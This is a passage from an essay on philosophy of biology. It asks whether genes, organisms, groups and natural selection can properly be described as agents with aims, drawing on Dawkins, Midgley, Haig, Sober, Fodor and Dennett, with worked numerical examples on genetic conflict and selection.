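Wilson gives the example of red fire ants, whose workers with one variant of the gene *Gp-9* behead queens that have two copies of the other variant, probably recognising them by smell. One biologist may say that the variant is eliminating its rival, and another that the workers are killing queens unlike themselves. Wilson thinks that biologists should move from the organism to another level only when a description of the whole organism fails, and he isn't sure that it fails here.

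It is therefore more useful to assess unity of purpose for a particular trait than for a whole organism. A plant's mitochondrial and nuclear genes, for example, may have opposed interests in its pollen but the same interests in its roots.

### The dispute over selfish genes

Richard Dawkins made the gene the best-known candidate for agency in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Bodies die in every generation, he argued, but copies of genes can last for millions of years, so biologists should ask which genes a trait helps to copy. He allowed himself to write about genes as if they had conscious aims, as long as he could always translate this "sloppy language" back into "respectable terms". For example, he took "Genes are trying to increase their numbers" to mean that the genes whose effects we tend to see are those whose effects have increased their numbers.

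The philosopher Mary Midgley, in *Gene-juggling* (1979), replied that genes "cannot be selfish or unselfish, any more than atoms can be jealous". She accepted metaphors in science, and regarded a scientific model as a metaphor whose misleading implications have been carefully removed. When biologists speak of a "mechanism", for instance, they have dropped the suggestion that mechanisms have inventors, and in her view they must not bring it back. Everyone would agree that calling genes "selfish" should not imply conscious motives. But she thought that Dawkins kept relying on that implication, because he could not get from selfish genes to selfish people without it, and that his occasional disclaimers had no force.

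She also attacked the genetics. Genes affect one another so much that few govern a piece of behaviour alone, and she saw no reason to expect evolution to have a single fundamental unit. Economists, similarly, count coins, workers or factories depending on the problem, without asking which is the fundamental unit of their subject.

Dawkins (1981), in *In Defence of Selfish Genes*, replied to Midgley that biologists define selfishness by its effects, not by motives. An entity is altruistic if its behaviour raises another's chances of survival at the expense of its own, and selfish if its behaviour does the opposite. An oak tree would be altruistic by this definition if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so shaded neighbouring saplings less. He asked why Midgley had not also told physicists that particles cannot have charm.

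He said that a gene "for" brown eyes accounts for a *difference* between individuals who have it and individuals who have a different version, given a normal environment and the usual other genes. It does not build brown eyes alone. Similarly, changing one word of a recipe may change the whole cake, although no crumb corresponds to that word.

Dawkins has the stronger argument about the word "selfish", which scientists may define as they like, and about what a gene "for" something means. But his definition covers only "selfish" and "altruistic", and the passages that Midgley quoted also describe the gene as leaping from body to body "for its own ends" and manipulating other genes. These phrases depend on his other defence, the promise that such language can be translated into literal terms, and he often leaves the translation to the reader. Dawkins denied that he had meant to say anything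 about human motives. Yet the first chapter of *The Selfish Gene* had said that "we are born selfish", a phrase he later disowned as misleading, so Midgley had not imagined the slide from genes to people. She regretted her tone more than her argument, and her rejoinder, *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism* (1983), set out to explain why she had written "so crossly".

Godfrey-Smith gave a more measured warning in 2009, calling the agential view of evolution a "trap". He argued that it helps people discover things in some contexts but tends to mislead them about foundations. Once people start thinking about little agents with agendas, he said, they find it hard to stop, even if they know they are using a metaphor. Dennett replied that he had expected a parade of biologists led astray by this way of thinking, and had found none in Godfrey-Smith's book.

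The geneticist Brian Charlesworth raised a simpler objection in his review of *Genes in Conflict*, a 2006 book by Austin Burt and Robert Trivers. He praised the book but complained about its language. Genes "do not 'want' anything", he wrote, because evolution is a mechanistic process in which the frequencies of genetic variants shift. Nobody in the dispute denies this. The disagreement is over whether biologists lose anything by avoiding words such as "want".

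### An act that divides the genome

Suppose an act would leave an animal with one fewer surviving offspring and its half-sibling, by the same mother but a different father, with three more. To decide whether natural selection favours the act, biologists multiply the half-sibling's gain by the relatedness between the two animals and compare the result with the first animal's loss. Gardner and Ubeda (2017) apply the same rule to single genes. They use "gene" to mean a particular piece of DNA in a particular body, with a history that includes which parent it came from.

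A mother gives each of her offspring one of her two copies of a gene. A copy that an animal inherited from her therefore has a relatedness of 0.5 to the animal's maternal half-sibling, which had an even chance of inheriting the same one. A copy from the father has a relatedness of 0, because the half-sibling has a different father. The average is 0.25.

| Gene in the animal | Relatedness | Benefit of 3, weighted | After the cost of 1 |
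|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited from the mother | 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Inherited from the father | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Average gene | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

Selection would favour helping if genes from the mother controlled the behaviour, and oppose it if genes from the father did. Averaging over the two sets of genes gives exactly the figure that biologists would calculate for the individual. Here it is −0.25, so the animal "should" not help. But this figure is a compromise between two opposed interests, and describing it as the animal's single goal hides them. If the benefit were only 1.5, it would count as 0.75 for the mother's genes, which is less than the cost, so selection would oppose helping whichever set of genes controlled it. The animal would then have unity of purpose about the act.

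Gardner and Ubeda sort such conflicts into three kinds. The first, which includes the half-sibling case, is over where genes have come from. The second is over where genes are going. For example, a father passes his X chromosome to all his daughters and none of his sons, so caring for daughters does more for the genes on it than for most of his other genes. The third arises because some genes occur more often in one sort of body than in another, so a trait's costs and benefits affect them in different proportions.

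David Haig, an evolutionary biologist, used reasoning of this kind to explain a puzzle about gene activity. For most genes in mammals, the copies from the two parents are about equally active. But a few hundred genes in mammals and seed plants are imprinted, which means that a copy's activity depends on which parent it came from, and often one copy is silent. Cells put different chemical marks on DNA in eggs and in sperm, so a gene does not need to know its origin.

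Haig considered a gene that makes a foetus take more from its mother during pregnancy, leaving her with less for later offspring. Those offspring may carry the foetus's maternal genes, but if other males father them, they will not carry its paternal ones. Selection should therefore favour a gene that is less active when inherited from the mother than when inherited from the father. In Haig's mathematical model, the maternal copy ends up silent and the paternal copy active, and once this arrangement is common, no alternative can displace it. The same variant can be active in one generation and silent in the next, because a copy that a daughter inherits from her father will be a maternal copy in her own young.

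The theory can be tested because it predicts which parent's copy of a gene should be active. Genes that promote growth in the womb should tend to be active when they come from the father, and genes that restrain growth when they come from the mother. Two mouse genes that Gardner and Ubeda give as examples of imprinting fit this prediction. *Igf2* promotes growth and is active mainly when it comes from the father, while *Grb10* restrains growth in the foetus and is active mainly when it comes from the mother. Ågren and Patten (2022), in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, judge that the data as a whole largely fit the theory, though Patten is not an outsider, having worked with Haig. Population geneticists have also confirmed, using models that don't mention strategies, that imprinting can evolve when relatives share more genes through one parent than through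 the other.

Imprinting can also move an organism away from its own optimum. In the half-sibling case, suppose some gene makes animals more helpful and selection has silenced the father's copy. The mother's copy then determines how much the animal helps, and helping leaves the animal 0.25 worse off on balance. If another imprinted gene makes animals less helpful, selection may favour greater activity in the father's copy of that gene in response, and each gene's activity can keep rising in response to the other's.

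### Why the shorthand needs a model

Asking what a gene would gain helped Haig find an explanation, but the same question can also give only half an answer. This could happen with a hypothetical gene that gets into 90 per cent of the eggs or sperm of a parent with one copy, instead of the usual half. Two copies of the gene kill the embryo. The *t*-haplotype, a stretch of chromosome in the house mouse, is similar but distorts inheritance only in males.

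Let *p* be the gene's frequency among eggs and sperm. If these meet at random, a fraction *p*² of fertilised eggs have two copies and die, and 2*p*(1 − *p*) have one copy. The frequency in the next generation is therefore

*p′* = 0.9 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*²) = 1.8*p* / (1 + *p*).

The gene's frequency rises from 1 per cent to about 1.8 per cent in one generation. It reaches about 15 per cent after five generations, 66 per cent after ten and 79 per cent after fifteen. It stops rising at 80 per cent, where 1 + *p* equals 1.8. At that frequency, 64 per cent of fertilised eggs have two copies and die.

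Saying "the gene wants to spread" correctly predicts the rise, but it doesn't explain why the gene stops at 80 per cent, and it leaves out the dead embryos. Somebody thinking about the gene's interests might notice that copies meet other copies more often as they become common. They could then guess that the rise would slow down, but not where it would end. That depends on how often carriers pass the gene on. If they passed it on every time, it would reach 100 per cent, at which point every embryo would die. If they passed it on half the time, like an ordinary gene, it would decline from the start.

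Reasoning from a gene's supposed aims led biologists to a doubtful prediction about the X chromosome. Females have two X chromosomes and males have one, so an X chromosome spends two thirds of its time in females. This seemed to imply that genes on it should evolve to benefit females, even if they harmed males somewhat. In 2019 Patten compared two models, one with a rare variant that helps males and harms females, and another with a variant that does the reverse. Ågren and Patten report that the variant that helps males became established more easily and settled at higher frequencies.

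The explanation is that Patten's models assumed a male gets the full effect of a variant from his single copy, while a female needs two copies. A female with a rare variant almost always has only one copy, so the variant affects males fully and females only partly. The variant spends twice as much time in females as in males, but this cancels out if a single copy gives a female exactly half the effect. Under other assumptions about a single copy's effect in females, the balance tips towards males. When Frank and Patten later dropped the assumption that females need two copies for the full effect, the balance could tip towards females again.

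Thomas Hitchcock and Andy Gardner described the result by separating the X chromosome's "agenda" from its "power". The agenda favours females, but whether it has any effect depends on what single and double copies do in each sex. This is a mild example of what Dennett had asked for. Nobody was led into a fruitless search, but an appealing argument about what a chromosome would want led to a prediction that failed once somebody specified the genetics.

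### Licensed anthropomorphizing

Ågren and Patten recommend keeping the question about aims but checking the answer with a mathematical model. They call this licensed anthropomorphizing, a term Alan Grafen introduced in 2002. A biologist studying an X chromosome first asks what she would do to improve her chances of transmission if she were a gene on it. She then builds a model of her answer, specifying which variants exist, what each does in each sex and how parents pass them on. The model provides the licence for talking about aims. If its results contradict her answer, as happened with Patten's model, she looks for the assumption responsible. She can also work in the other direction, using talk of aims to make sense of a surprising result in a model.

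John Maynard Smith had described much the same practice. He was willing to think "as loosely as necessary" to get an idea, but then wanted to write down the equations and show that the idea worked.

Ågren and Patten argue that models alone are not enough either. In one standard model of imprinting, every female mates with exactly two males, an assumption made to keep the mathematics manageable. Such models confirm that imprinting can evolve, but they tend to treat it as an odd effect on the fitness of individuals, which hides the conflict between maternal and paternal genes. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, goes further in defending talk of agents. Biologists accept fractions of a rabbit in population models because the models make good predictions. He argues that anyone who says a trait has an optimum already has in mind some agent with some goal, for which that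 value of the trait would be best.

Critics could accept the whole procedure and still reject part of what its supporters say about it. For Charlesworth, the explanation would lie in the finished model, which contains frequencies and rates of survival but no wants. Asking what she would do as a gene is how the biologist arrived at that model. Midgley would add that a successful model does not mean that DNA has a self. Both points are right, but neither undermines the procedure, because we can be justified in using a description that is not literally true.

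Godfrey-Smith's worry is harder to meet. Biologists can use a model to test a particular hypothesis about conflict, but not to test their habit of proposing such hypotheses. Ågren and Patten themselves give an example. Mitochondrial genes usually come from one parent, while most other genes come from both, and this explains a good deal of conflict between them. The same argument should apply to the genes in chloroplasts, the structures in which plants carry out photosynthesis, because those genes also usually come from one parent. Yet conflicts involving chloroplasts seem to be extremely rare. Researchers who look only for rival interests may overlook whatever prevents conflict there.

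### How a divided genome can make one organism

If genes conflict so readily, it is surprising that biologists have had so much success treating whole organisms as agents. Egbert Leigh suggested an explanation in 1971 when he compared the genome to a parliament. The invented gene that stops spreading at 80 per cent shows how this might work. When a parent carries one copy, 90 per cent of its eggs or sperm contain the gene, and four out of five of these meet another copy, so 72 per cent of its offspring die. If a variant of some gene on another chromosome restored fair inheritance, only 40 per cent would die. The proportion that survived would rise from 28 to 60 per cent, and the suppressor would spread with the survivors. Almost every other gene in the genome could mutate into such a suppressor and benefit, so the distorting gene is far outnumbered.

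*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* reports models of several such contests. In one, genes on the sex chromosomes distort the proportion of sons and daughters. In another, plasmids (small loops of DNA in bacteria) conflict with the bacterial chromosome over producing substances that benefit neighbouring cells. In a third, imprinted genes conflict with the other genes over altruism. The cases are very different biologically, but in each the outcome generally favoured the majority of genes. This would explain why predictions based on the organism's fitness so often succeed, even though selfish genetic elements are common.

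Haig is less confident that the majority prevails. In *Genetic dissent and individual compromise* (2014) he argues that imprinting and the reshuffling of genes divide the genome into factions, and that in some dealings with relatives there may be no dominant faction. He proposes thinking of the organism as an arbiter among competing interests, which can be well adapted even if its traits are not the best possible for any faction. In the half-sibling case, most genes are not imprinted, and for them the act scores −0.25, so a parliament would vote against helping. But if a few imprinted genes control the behaviour, the majority's interest may not decide the outcome.

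Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, compares a whole with its parts without first deciding whether either is an agent. He starts with what the parts normally do. Cells, for instance, survive and divide, but they compete for limited food and space. On his account, a whole is more of an agent than its parts if its organisation resolves these conflicts better than the same parts could without that organisation. The cells of a human body, for example, form a colony of tens of trillions that lives for decades on dry land, which loose single cells do not normally do.

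Watson adds that such a whole must be able to put off gains. He pictures a ball that has rolled into a small hollow on a hillside and can reach the valley only by first going up. A system faces the same problem when each part has settled into the best position available given where the others are, but all of them could do better after a rearrangement that first makes things worse. Watson calls the system's behaviour goal-directed if the relationships among its parts hold information that guides it through that worse period towards the better arrangement. He acknowledges that the result depends on which parts and which normal behaviour one chooses at the start. His measure can therefore show that a body is more of an agent than its cells, but not that it is an agent in absolute terms.

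### Committees, markets and flocks

Animal groups seldom have unity of purpose, because their members compete. Gardner holds that biologists may treat a group as an agent trying to maximise its fitness only if natural selection within the group is absent or negligible, as it is when all the members are clones. A body is nearly a group of clones, so biologists can describe a white blood cell that engulfs a bacterium as acting for its own genes or as part of the body's response to infection, and the predictions are identical. Okasha is stricter, and reserves group agency for cases like the most integrated insect colonies, which resemble organisms. If a herd of deer escaped predators only because each deer was fast, he would credit the speed to the individual deer, even if they were clones.

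Human groups need a different test, because their members can agree on aims that have nothing to do with leaving descendants. Christian List and Philip Pettit proposed one in *Group Agency* (2011). In their account, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it wants them to be, and the capacity to act on both together. It must also be rational enough that these states usually fit together. A group can meet these conditions, but voting alone does not ensure that it will.

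Three trustees of a village hall agree that they should replace the roof if it is unsafe and they have enough money, and not otherwise.

| | The roof is unsafe | There is enough money | Replace the roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each trustee's judgements are consistent, but those of the majority conflict. A majority thinks the roof is unsafe, a majority thinks there is enough money, and a majority thinks the trustees should leave the roof alone. No group could act sensibly for long on such judgements. The trustees can avoid this by voting only on the first two questions and accepting whatever follows. The committee then replaces the roof, although two of its three members would not have done so on their own. List and Pettit conclude that a group's view need not be the majority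 view of its members, and that a group which keeps its judgements coherent in this way can be an agent in its own right.

They mean this literally. Their conditions concern what a group's judgements and aims do, much as Dennett's concern prediction, so someone who shares Searle's view of the thirsty lawn may still hold that only the trustees have beliefs. Even on that view, "the committee decided to replace the roof" describes something definite, namely a question, a procedure for settling it and an outcome that binds the members.

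A flock of starlings has much less than this. It shows some persistence and plasticity, since it turns away from a falcon and closes up again after the falcon splits it. But each bird is responding to its neighbours, and the flock's shape results from these responses. Nothing in the flock or in how the birds are arranged represents where the flock as a whole should go or detects conflicts between its "decisions".

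Markets are a harder case. Prices combine information that no single trader has, and they recover after many disturbances. A market also lets buyers and sellers satisfy more of their wishes than they could without it, so it would probably score above zero on Watson's measure. It also removes some inconsistencies. If wheat is cheaper in one town than in the next, traders buy it in the first and sell it in the second until the difference shrinks to the cost of transport. But each trader does this for a profit, and would be just as willing to profit from keeping the prices apart. Buyers want low prices and sellers want high ones, and they have not agreed to serve any third aim that belongs to the market.

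Economists treat some groups, notably firms and households, as single agents. Veit points out that this works, roughly as in biology, when conflict among the members is low. A firm whose board sets policy and corrects its own inconsistencies is much like the committee, and "the firm intends to close the factory" may be literally true of it. "The market wants lower interest rates" needs expanding into a claim about traders, such as that many of them hold shares and expect share prices to rise if rates fall, though others will have bet the opposite way.

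## Deciding whether natural selection itself intends anything

Okasha holds that evolution has no goals. This is harder to accept than it sounds, because biologists commonly say that nature selected hearts *for* pumping blood. A shopper who selects a melon for its smell has the smell in mind, even if all the fragrant melons are also yellow. If natural selection has nothing in mind, it is not obvious what a biologist can mean by saying it selected hearts for one property and not another.

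### Selection of and selection for

Elliott Sober, an American philosopher of biology, introduced a distinction for such cases in 1984. In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, Sober (2010) returns to the toy he first used to explain it. Discs divide the inside of the toy into levels, and the holes in the discs get smaller from top to bottom. The largest balls are all red, the medium ones all yellow and the smallest all green. When someone shakes the toy, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow ones settle in the middle and the green ones reach the bottom.

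The balls that get through the holes are both small and green, so there is selection *of* small balls and *of* green balls. But there is selection *for* smallness only, because a ball's size lets it through and its colour makes no difference. A small ball painted red would still fall to the bottom, and a large green one would stick at the top.

A population undergoes selection for a trait if the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. If animals with hearts replace animals without them, both the pumping and the thumping become more common, but only the pumping helped them survive and reproduce. The thumping is a "free-rider", a trait that spreads because it comes with a helpful one.

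Free-riders are common. A gene may have two effects, only one of them useful, and a harmful gene can spread because it lies close to a useful one on the same chromosome. In a forty-year experiment, Russian researchers bred silver foxes for tameness. After about thirty generations, the tame foxes also tended to have floppy ears, short curly tails and white patches. The researchers selected for tameness, and the selection of floppy ears was a side effect.

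The researchers knew what they were breeding for, but in the wild, biologists have to separate the traits to find out which one matters. Sober describes how they do this with two genes that always occur together. They disable the first gene in some laboratory animals, the second in others and both in a third group, then compare how well the groups survive and reproduce.

### Fodor's argument

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind at Rutgers University, thought that this left a gap in the theory of natural selection. He was an atheist and accepted that living things share common ancestors, but he doubted that selection explains their traits. He first set out these doubts for a general audience in 2007, in *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, an essay in the London Review of Books.

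His main example was the cathedral of San Marco in Venice, where arches hold up a dome. Where the arches meet, they leave roughly triangular spaces called spandrels. In such a building, arches and spandrels always occur together. We can still say that the arches are there to hold up the dome and that the spandrels are a by-product, because the architect meant to hold up the dome, not to make spandrels. Fodor asked what would settle the matter if cathedrals grew wild, with no architect. Darwin had compared nature with a breeder, but we can ask a breeder, unlike nature, which trait she wants.

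He developed the argument in a paper of 2008, *Against Darwinism*, and then with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini in Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). With the first step made explicit, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Two traits, such as pumping and thumping, always occur together in a population.
2. If there was selection for pumping but not for thumping, then something must be true about what would have happened if the two had come apart. Pumping would have spread without thumping, but thumping would not have spread without pumping.
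3. Only two things could make that true: a mind that was choosing the pumping, or a law about which traits there is selection for.
4. Natural selection has no mind.
5. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends on the creature that has it and on the circumstances.
6. So it is not true that there was selection for pumping but not for thumping.

The two sides disagree even about what the conclusion means. Sober quotes passages from the book that seem to deny that there is any fact about which trait was selected for. In their replies in the paperback edition, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini call it preposterous to deny that one of two traits may cause an animal's success while the other doesn't, or that scientists can find out which one does. They say that their target is the theory. In their view, natural selection can respond only to the correlation between a trait and success,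 and two traits that always occur together correlate with success equally.

### Does selecting for something require a mind or a law?

Most critics reject step 3. Nobody in the main dispute rejects step 4, and Sober also accepts step 2, though he thinks it needs refining.

Simon Blackburn, a philosopher at Cambridge, wrote to the London Review of Books that animals with eyes weigh slightly more because of the proteins in their eyeballs, but that only the eyes' sensitivity to light gives them an advantage. Fodor, who wrote in another reply that "Selection doesn't focus: it just happens," answered that Blackburn had explained how *we* tell the two traits apart. We can imagine or arrange cases in which one trait occurs without the other, he argued, but selection cannot consider such cases.

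This is true, but causes in general do not consider alternatives. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's own example is a drinker who gets tipsy on whisky with ice. As they point out, he can find out which ingredient is responsible by trying each alone. But the whisky made him tipsy before he ran that test, and his brain did not have to work out that the ice was harmless. Alcohol's effect on the brain determines what would have happened with neat whisky. In the same way, what circulation does for an animal determines what would happen to a silent heart that still pumped blood.

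Ned Block and Philip Kitcher therefore reject step 3, arguing that causation itself provides the distinction. If a moth's dark colour helps it survive, nothing further is needed to distinguish the colour from the traits that accompany it. Okasha made the same argument in his review of the book. Cobb (2010) quotes him as saying that the distinction between selection for a trait and free-riding is just the ordinary one between causality and correlation.

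Peter Godfrey-Smith rejects step 3 on the same grounds: if one of two linked traits is causing reproductive success, there is selection for that trait. According to *At last, a proper review of Fodor and Piatelli-Palmerini* (2010), a blog post about his review, he also found that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini treat selection as an agent themselves, despite criticizing appeals to Mother Nature. They seem to picture something that must tell the traits apart before it can act on one of them, and then object that it has no way to do so.

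Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that such answers make the theory empty. If "there was selection for pumping" just means that pumping caused reproductive success, then the first claim cannot explain the second, just as John's being a bachelor cannot explain his being unmarried. They are right about those two claims. But biologists explain why hearts are common now by what hearts did for earlier animals, and that explanation is not true by definition, because a useful trait can fail to be inherited or can die out when a flood drowns the few animals that have it.

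Sober also answers two objections to the toy. The first is that we understand it only because we know how it works inside. Sober replies that its insides are not enough, because what matters is the relation between the balls and the holes, as it is between organisms and their surroundings. The second is that a sieve's purpose depends on its user. A cook sifting flour wants the small grains, while a prospector panning for gold wants the large ones. Sober agrees that someone has to decide whether getting to the bottom of the toy counts as winning, but whichever way they decide, size determines the result and colour does not. With natural selection nobody has to decide, because only organisms that reproduce have descendants.

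### Are there laws of selection?

Sober also rejects step 5. He points out that the pull of gravity on the earth depends on the sun, the moon and everything else, yet there are laws of gravity. He thinks biologists already have general statements about selection, which they usually call models.

His example is a simplified version of Ronald Fisher's 1930 model of the sex ratio. Suppose that a population of 60 males and 40 females mates at random and has 120 young. Each has one father and one mother, so males average two offspring and females average three. A mother who had daughters will therefore tend to have more grandchildren than one who had the same number of sons, provided that sons and daughters take the same resources to rear. There is selection for producing daughters until females are no longer scarce. We can use the model to predict what *would* happen in any population of this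 kind, including ones that have never existed, which is what Fodor wanted from a law.

Sober thinks that such models are true a priori when biologists state them carefully, much as theorems are. If a law has to be an empirical discovery, these models are not laws. But then step 3 is wrong, because the models still support claims about what would have happened.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answer that the law of gravity refers only to masses and distances, whereas a law about fitness would have to refer to every kind of creature and environment. To show how many kinds there are, they mention having heard that more than ten thousand species live in Central Park. They concede that they have shown only that there are probably no such laws. They may be right about a single law covering every adaptation, but Fisher's model refers to neither species nor habitats, and it applies to fish as well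 as deer if they meet its conditions.

### Where selection and intention differ

Fodor's polar bear example is more difficult than the thumping heart. He asked whether the bears were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings. Tim Lewens, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, suggested dyeing some bears green. If they did just as well, that would be evidence that the fur had evolved for warmth and that its whiteness was a side effect. But if they did worse, the experiment would not show whether whiteness or camouflage had been selected for, because green bears would lack both. Lewens did not think this mattered, since being white is how the bears are camouflaged. Jerry Coyne and Kitcher, in another letter to the London Review of Books, agreed that nobody has to choose between the two. If all the white bears had by chance been born on Thursdays, biologists could still say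 that being born on a Thursday had played no part.

Fodor replied that whiteness and camouflage are different, because a bear in an orange landscape could be white but not camouflaged. He was right, and the difference matters to an intention in a way that it doesn't to selection. Suppose one breeder wants white cubs and another wants cubs that match the landscape. In the snow they keep the same cubs, but if the landscape turned orange they would keep different ones. An intention is an aim at something *under a description*, a feature philosophers call "intensionality" (spelt with an *s*), and Fodor's argument rests on it. In a landscape that has always been white, nothing in the process of selection corresponds to the difference between the two breeders. Biologists can say that whiteness helped the bears by hiding them, which is all they need to say, but they cannot ask whether nature had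 whiteness or camouflage in mind.

### Dennett's reasons without a reasoner

Daniel Dennett rejected step 3 in a different way. He thought something can happen for a reason that nobody has in mind. He called such reasons "free-floating rationales" in a 1983 paper and kept using the idea for the rest of his career.

One of his examples is a plover that nests on the ground. When a fox comes near, the plover flutters away as though it had a broken wing. The fox follows what looks like an easy meal, and once it is far enough from the nest, the plover flies off. There is a good reason for this performance, since it saves the chicks, but the plover may understand very little of it. A newly hatched cuckoo that pushes its host's eggs out of the nest presumably understands nothing, but there is a good reason for this too, since the cuckoo won't have to share its food.

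Dennett held that natural selection is sensitive to such reasons. Plovers whose displays misled foxes raised more chicks than other plovers, so the displays improved over many generations as if someone had been thinking about them. He was therefore willing to write that "Mother Nature" had chosen a design for one reason and not another, as long as readers understood that she represented neither the choice nor the reason. He thought that biologists can justify such language by using it successfully. A biologist who asks what the plover's display is for can predict that the bird will lead the fox away from the nest.

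Dennett also denied that the answer must always be precise. A frog snaps at flies, but it also snaps at other small dark things that move past. Fodor asked whether the frog's tongue had evolved to catch flies or small dark moving things. Dennett thought that no hidden fact settles this, and that the contents of our own beliefs are indeterminate in the same way, though less noticeably.

Fodor objected that anyone who uses a metaphor must be able to replace it with a literal statement when asked. He complained in the London Review of Books that Dennett explained Mother Nature's intentions by appealing to biological functions. Fodor thought the notion of a function also requires a mind, so the appeal left the metaphor unexplained. Dennett can, however, use Sober's definition to give an acceptable literal statement that doesn't mention Mother Nature. "Mother Nature gave bears white fur to hide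 them" becomes "white fur made ancestral bears more successful by hiding them, and their descendants inherited it".

Another difficulty for Dennett is that the word "reason" has two meanings. Rust may be the reason *why* a bridge collapsed, but we wouldn't say the bridge collapsed *for* a reason. A critic could say that free-floating rationales are only reasons of the first kind, described in flattering terms. I think Dennett has a partial answer, since broken-wing displays became more common because of what they achieved, and bridge collapses don't. That difference justifies asking what a display is for, but it doesn't show that anybody had that purpose.

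Dennett's own test, whether attributing intentions improves our predictions, also counts against attributing them to Mother Nature. The prediction about the plover comes from asking what would benefit the plover, and adding that Mother Nature wanted to benefit it doesn't let us predict anything more. She would also seem to have no settled purpose. She would have to favour both the mitochondrial genes that stop a plant from making pollen and the nuclear genes that restore pollen production. She wouldn't even reliably want fitter populations. Sober notes that the average number of offspring need not rise while fitter traits replace less fit ones, and a gene that distorts inheritance can spread even though it kills embryos.

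### Evolution as a learner

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini compared Darwin's theory with B. F. Skinner's theory of learning, in which an animal tries various behaviours and repeats those that its surroundings reward. They meant this as a criticism, since most psychologists had abandoned Skinner's theory as a general account of the mind. In *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, Stevan Harnad argues that Fodor drew the wrong conclusions from the analogy. Others view the comparison with learning more favourably, reasoning that if evolution learns, perhaps it has something like knowledge, even if it began without any.

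The comparison has a mathematical basis. In each generation, natural selection multiplies the share of each type by its fitness and divides by the average fitness of the population:

new share = old share × fitness / average fitness.

Bayes' rule has the same form. A person who considers several hypotheses multiplies the probability of each by its likelihood, which is how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence, and then divides by the average likelihood:

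new probability = old probability × likelihood / average likelihood.

In the flock of sheep, the hardy and delicate types each start at 50 per cent. The hardy sheep have a fitness of 1.2 and the delicate ones 1.0, so the average is 1.1. The hardy sheep's new share is 0.5 × 1.2 / 1.1, or 54.5 per cent. Suppose that a doctor thinks two diagnoses equally likely, and a test result is 1.2 times as probable under the first. Her confidence in the first should also rise to 54.5 per cent. After ten such results, if each is independent of the others, it should be about 86 per cent, the same as the proportion of hardy sheep after ten generations.

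Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry made a more ambitious claim in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), that evolution can generalize from past experience as a good learner does. A good learner remembers which answers were right and also picks up regularities that it can use in new situations. They argued that evolution can do this because selection changes how organisms develop, and so changes which variations are likely to appear next.

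Suppose a species has lived through periods that favoured long legs and periods that favoured short ones, but has always needed front and back legs of equal length. Selection will favour interactions among genes that make all four legs grow together, so later mutations will tend to lengthen or shorten all the legs at once. If the species enters an environment that favours a leg length it has never had, useful variants will appear sooner than if each leg varied separately. A regularity in the population's past has shaped how it varies, much as regularities in training data shape a neural network when training strengthens the connections between units that are often active together.

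Computer models support part of this. Watson and colleagues (2014) showed that an evolving network of genes could store several body plans that selection had favoured and produce them again later. Kostas Kouvaris and colleagues (2017) found that noise and a penalty on connections, which both help machine-learning systems to generalise, also helped simulated populations to evolve forms that suited new conditions. These models use simplified genomes. They show that the process is possible, but how much it has contributed to real evolution is much harder to determine.

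Watson has since explained why past success is not enough for learning. He describes two small neural networks trained on the same four examples. Both classify all four correctly, but they classify only half of the possible inputs the same way, so they can give different answers for a new one. This resembles Fodor's problem, since the examples fit two rules equally well. The networks differ because their connections happen to have become organised differently, and no trainer need have chosen that difference.

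Later proposals have moved further from Darwin. Vitaly Vanchurin and colleagues (2022) described the whole of evolution, including the origin of life, as learning at many levels at once. In 2024, Watson, Lewens, Levin and others argued that some networks can organise themselves adaptively without natural selection if their connections give way slightly under stress and something occasionally disturbs the network. They called this "natural induction". If they are right, some of what looks like learning in evolution comes from the organisms and other systems that evolve rather than from selection.

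### What the shared equation does not supply

The doctor's 54.5 is her confidence that a patient has a certain illness, whereas the flock's 54.5 is the percentage of sheep that are hardy and isn't about anything. A biologist can treat each type of sheep as a "hypothesis" about the hillside, but that interpretation comes from the biologist, just as a thermostat's "beliefs" come from the observer who attributes them to it. The likeness is also imperfect because producing daughters becomes less advantageous as more parents do it, while a test result does not become less probable as more doctors accept the diagnosis.

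Even a process that really had beliefs would also need a goal to intend anything. A weather forecaster can use Bayes' rule to update her probabilities correctly and have no preference between rain and sunshine. Fitness only measures how many descendants each type leaves, so it doesn't give evolution a goal. The equation would work the same way if every type were heading for extinction.

The equation contains only the present shares and the present fitnesses, so later events cannot affect the result. If a hard winter is coming in five years, thick-fleeced sheep do not become more common this year to prepare for it. Evolved development can look like preparation when a species meets conditions it has met before. The legs in the example would vary together in the future because matching legs had been useful in the past. If front legs longer than back ones became useful, the tendency to vary together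 would hinder their evolution.

A person who intends something often accepts a loss now for a later gain. Watson treats this as the mark of goal-directed behaviour. Biologists' standard way of asking whether evolution can do it is to picture a valley of low fitness between two peaks. Suppose that either of two new gene variants alone leaves a sheep with 10 per cent fewer surviving lambs than usual, but that both together give it 30 per cent more. If sheep with only the first variant make up 1 per cent of a large flock and breed true, their share will fall to about 0.35 per cent after ten generations, and the potential benefit of having both variants does not slow the decline.

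Populations do sometimes cross such valleys. In a small flock, sheep with the first variant may survive by luck until the second appears in one of their lambs. Levin and Resnik (2026) propose judging claims about goals by experiment. To test whether this is a case of aiming, one could keep everything about the first variant the same but make having both variants fatal instead of helpful. Until a lamb with both was born, the sheep with one variant would fare exactly as before. A shepherd who knew about the two variants, by contrast, would keep the poor breeders and wait if having both was helpful, but not if it was fatal.

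## Testing a claim of control

Something without aims can still have large effects, and people often call those effects control. They say that the climate controls where a plant grows, a queen ant controls her colony and a parasite controls its host. Daniel Dennett separated two meanings of "control" in *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will.

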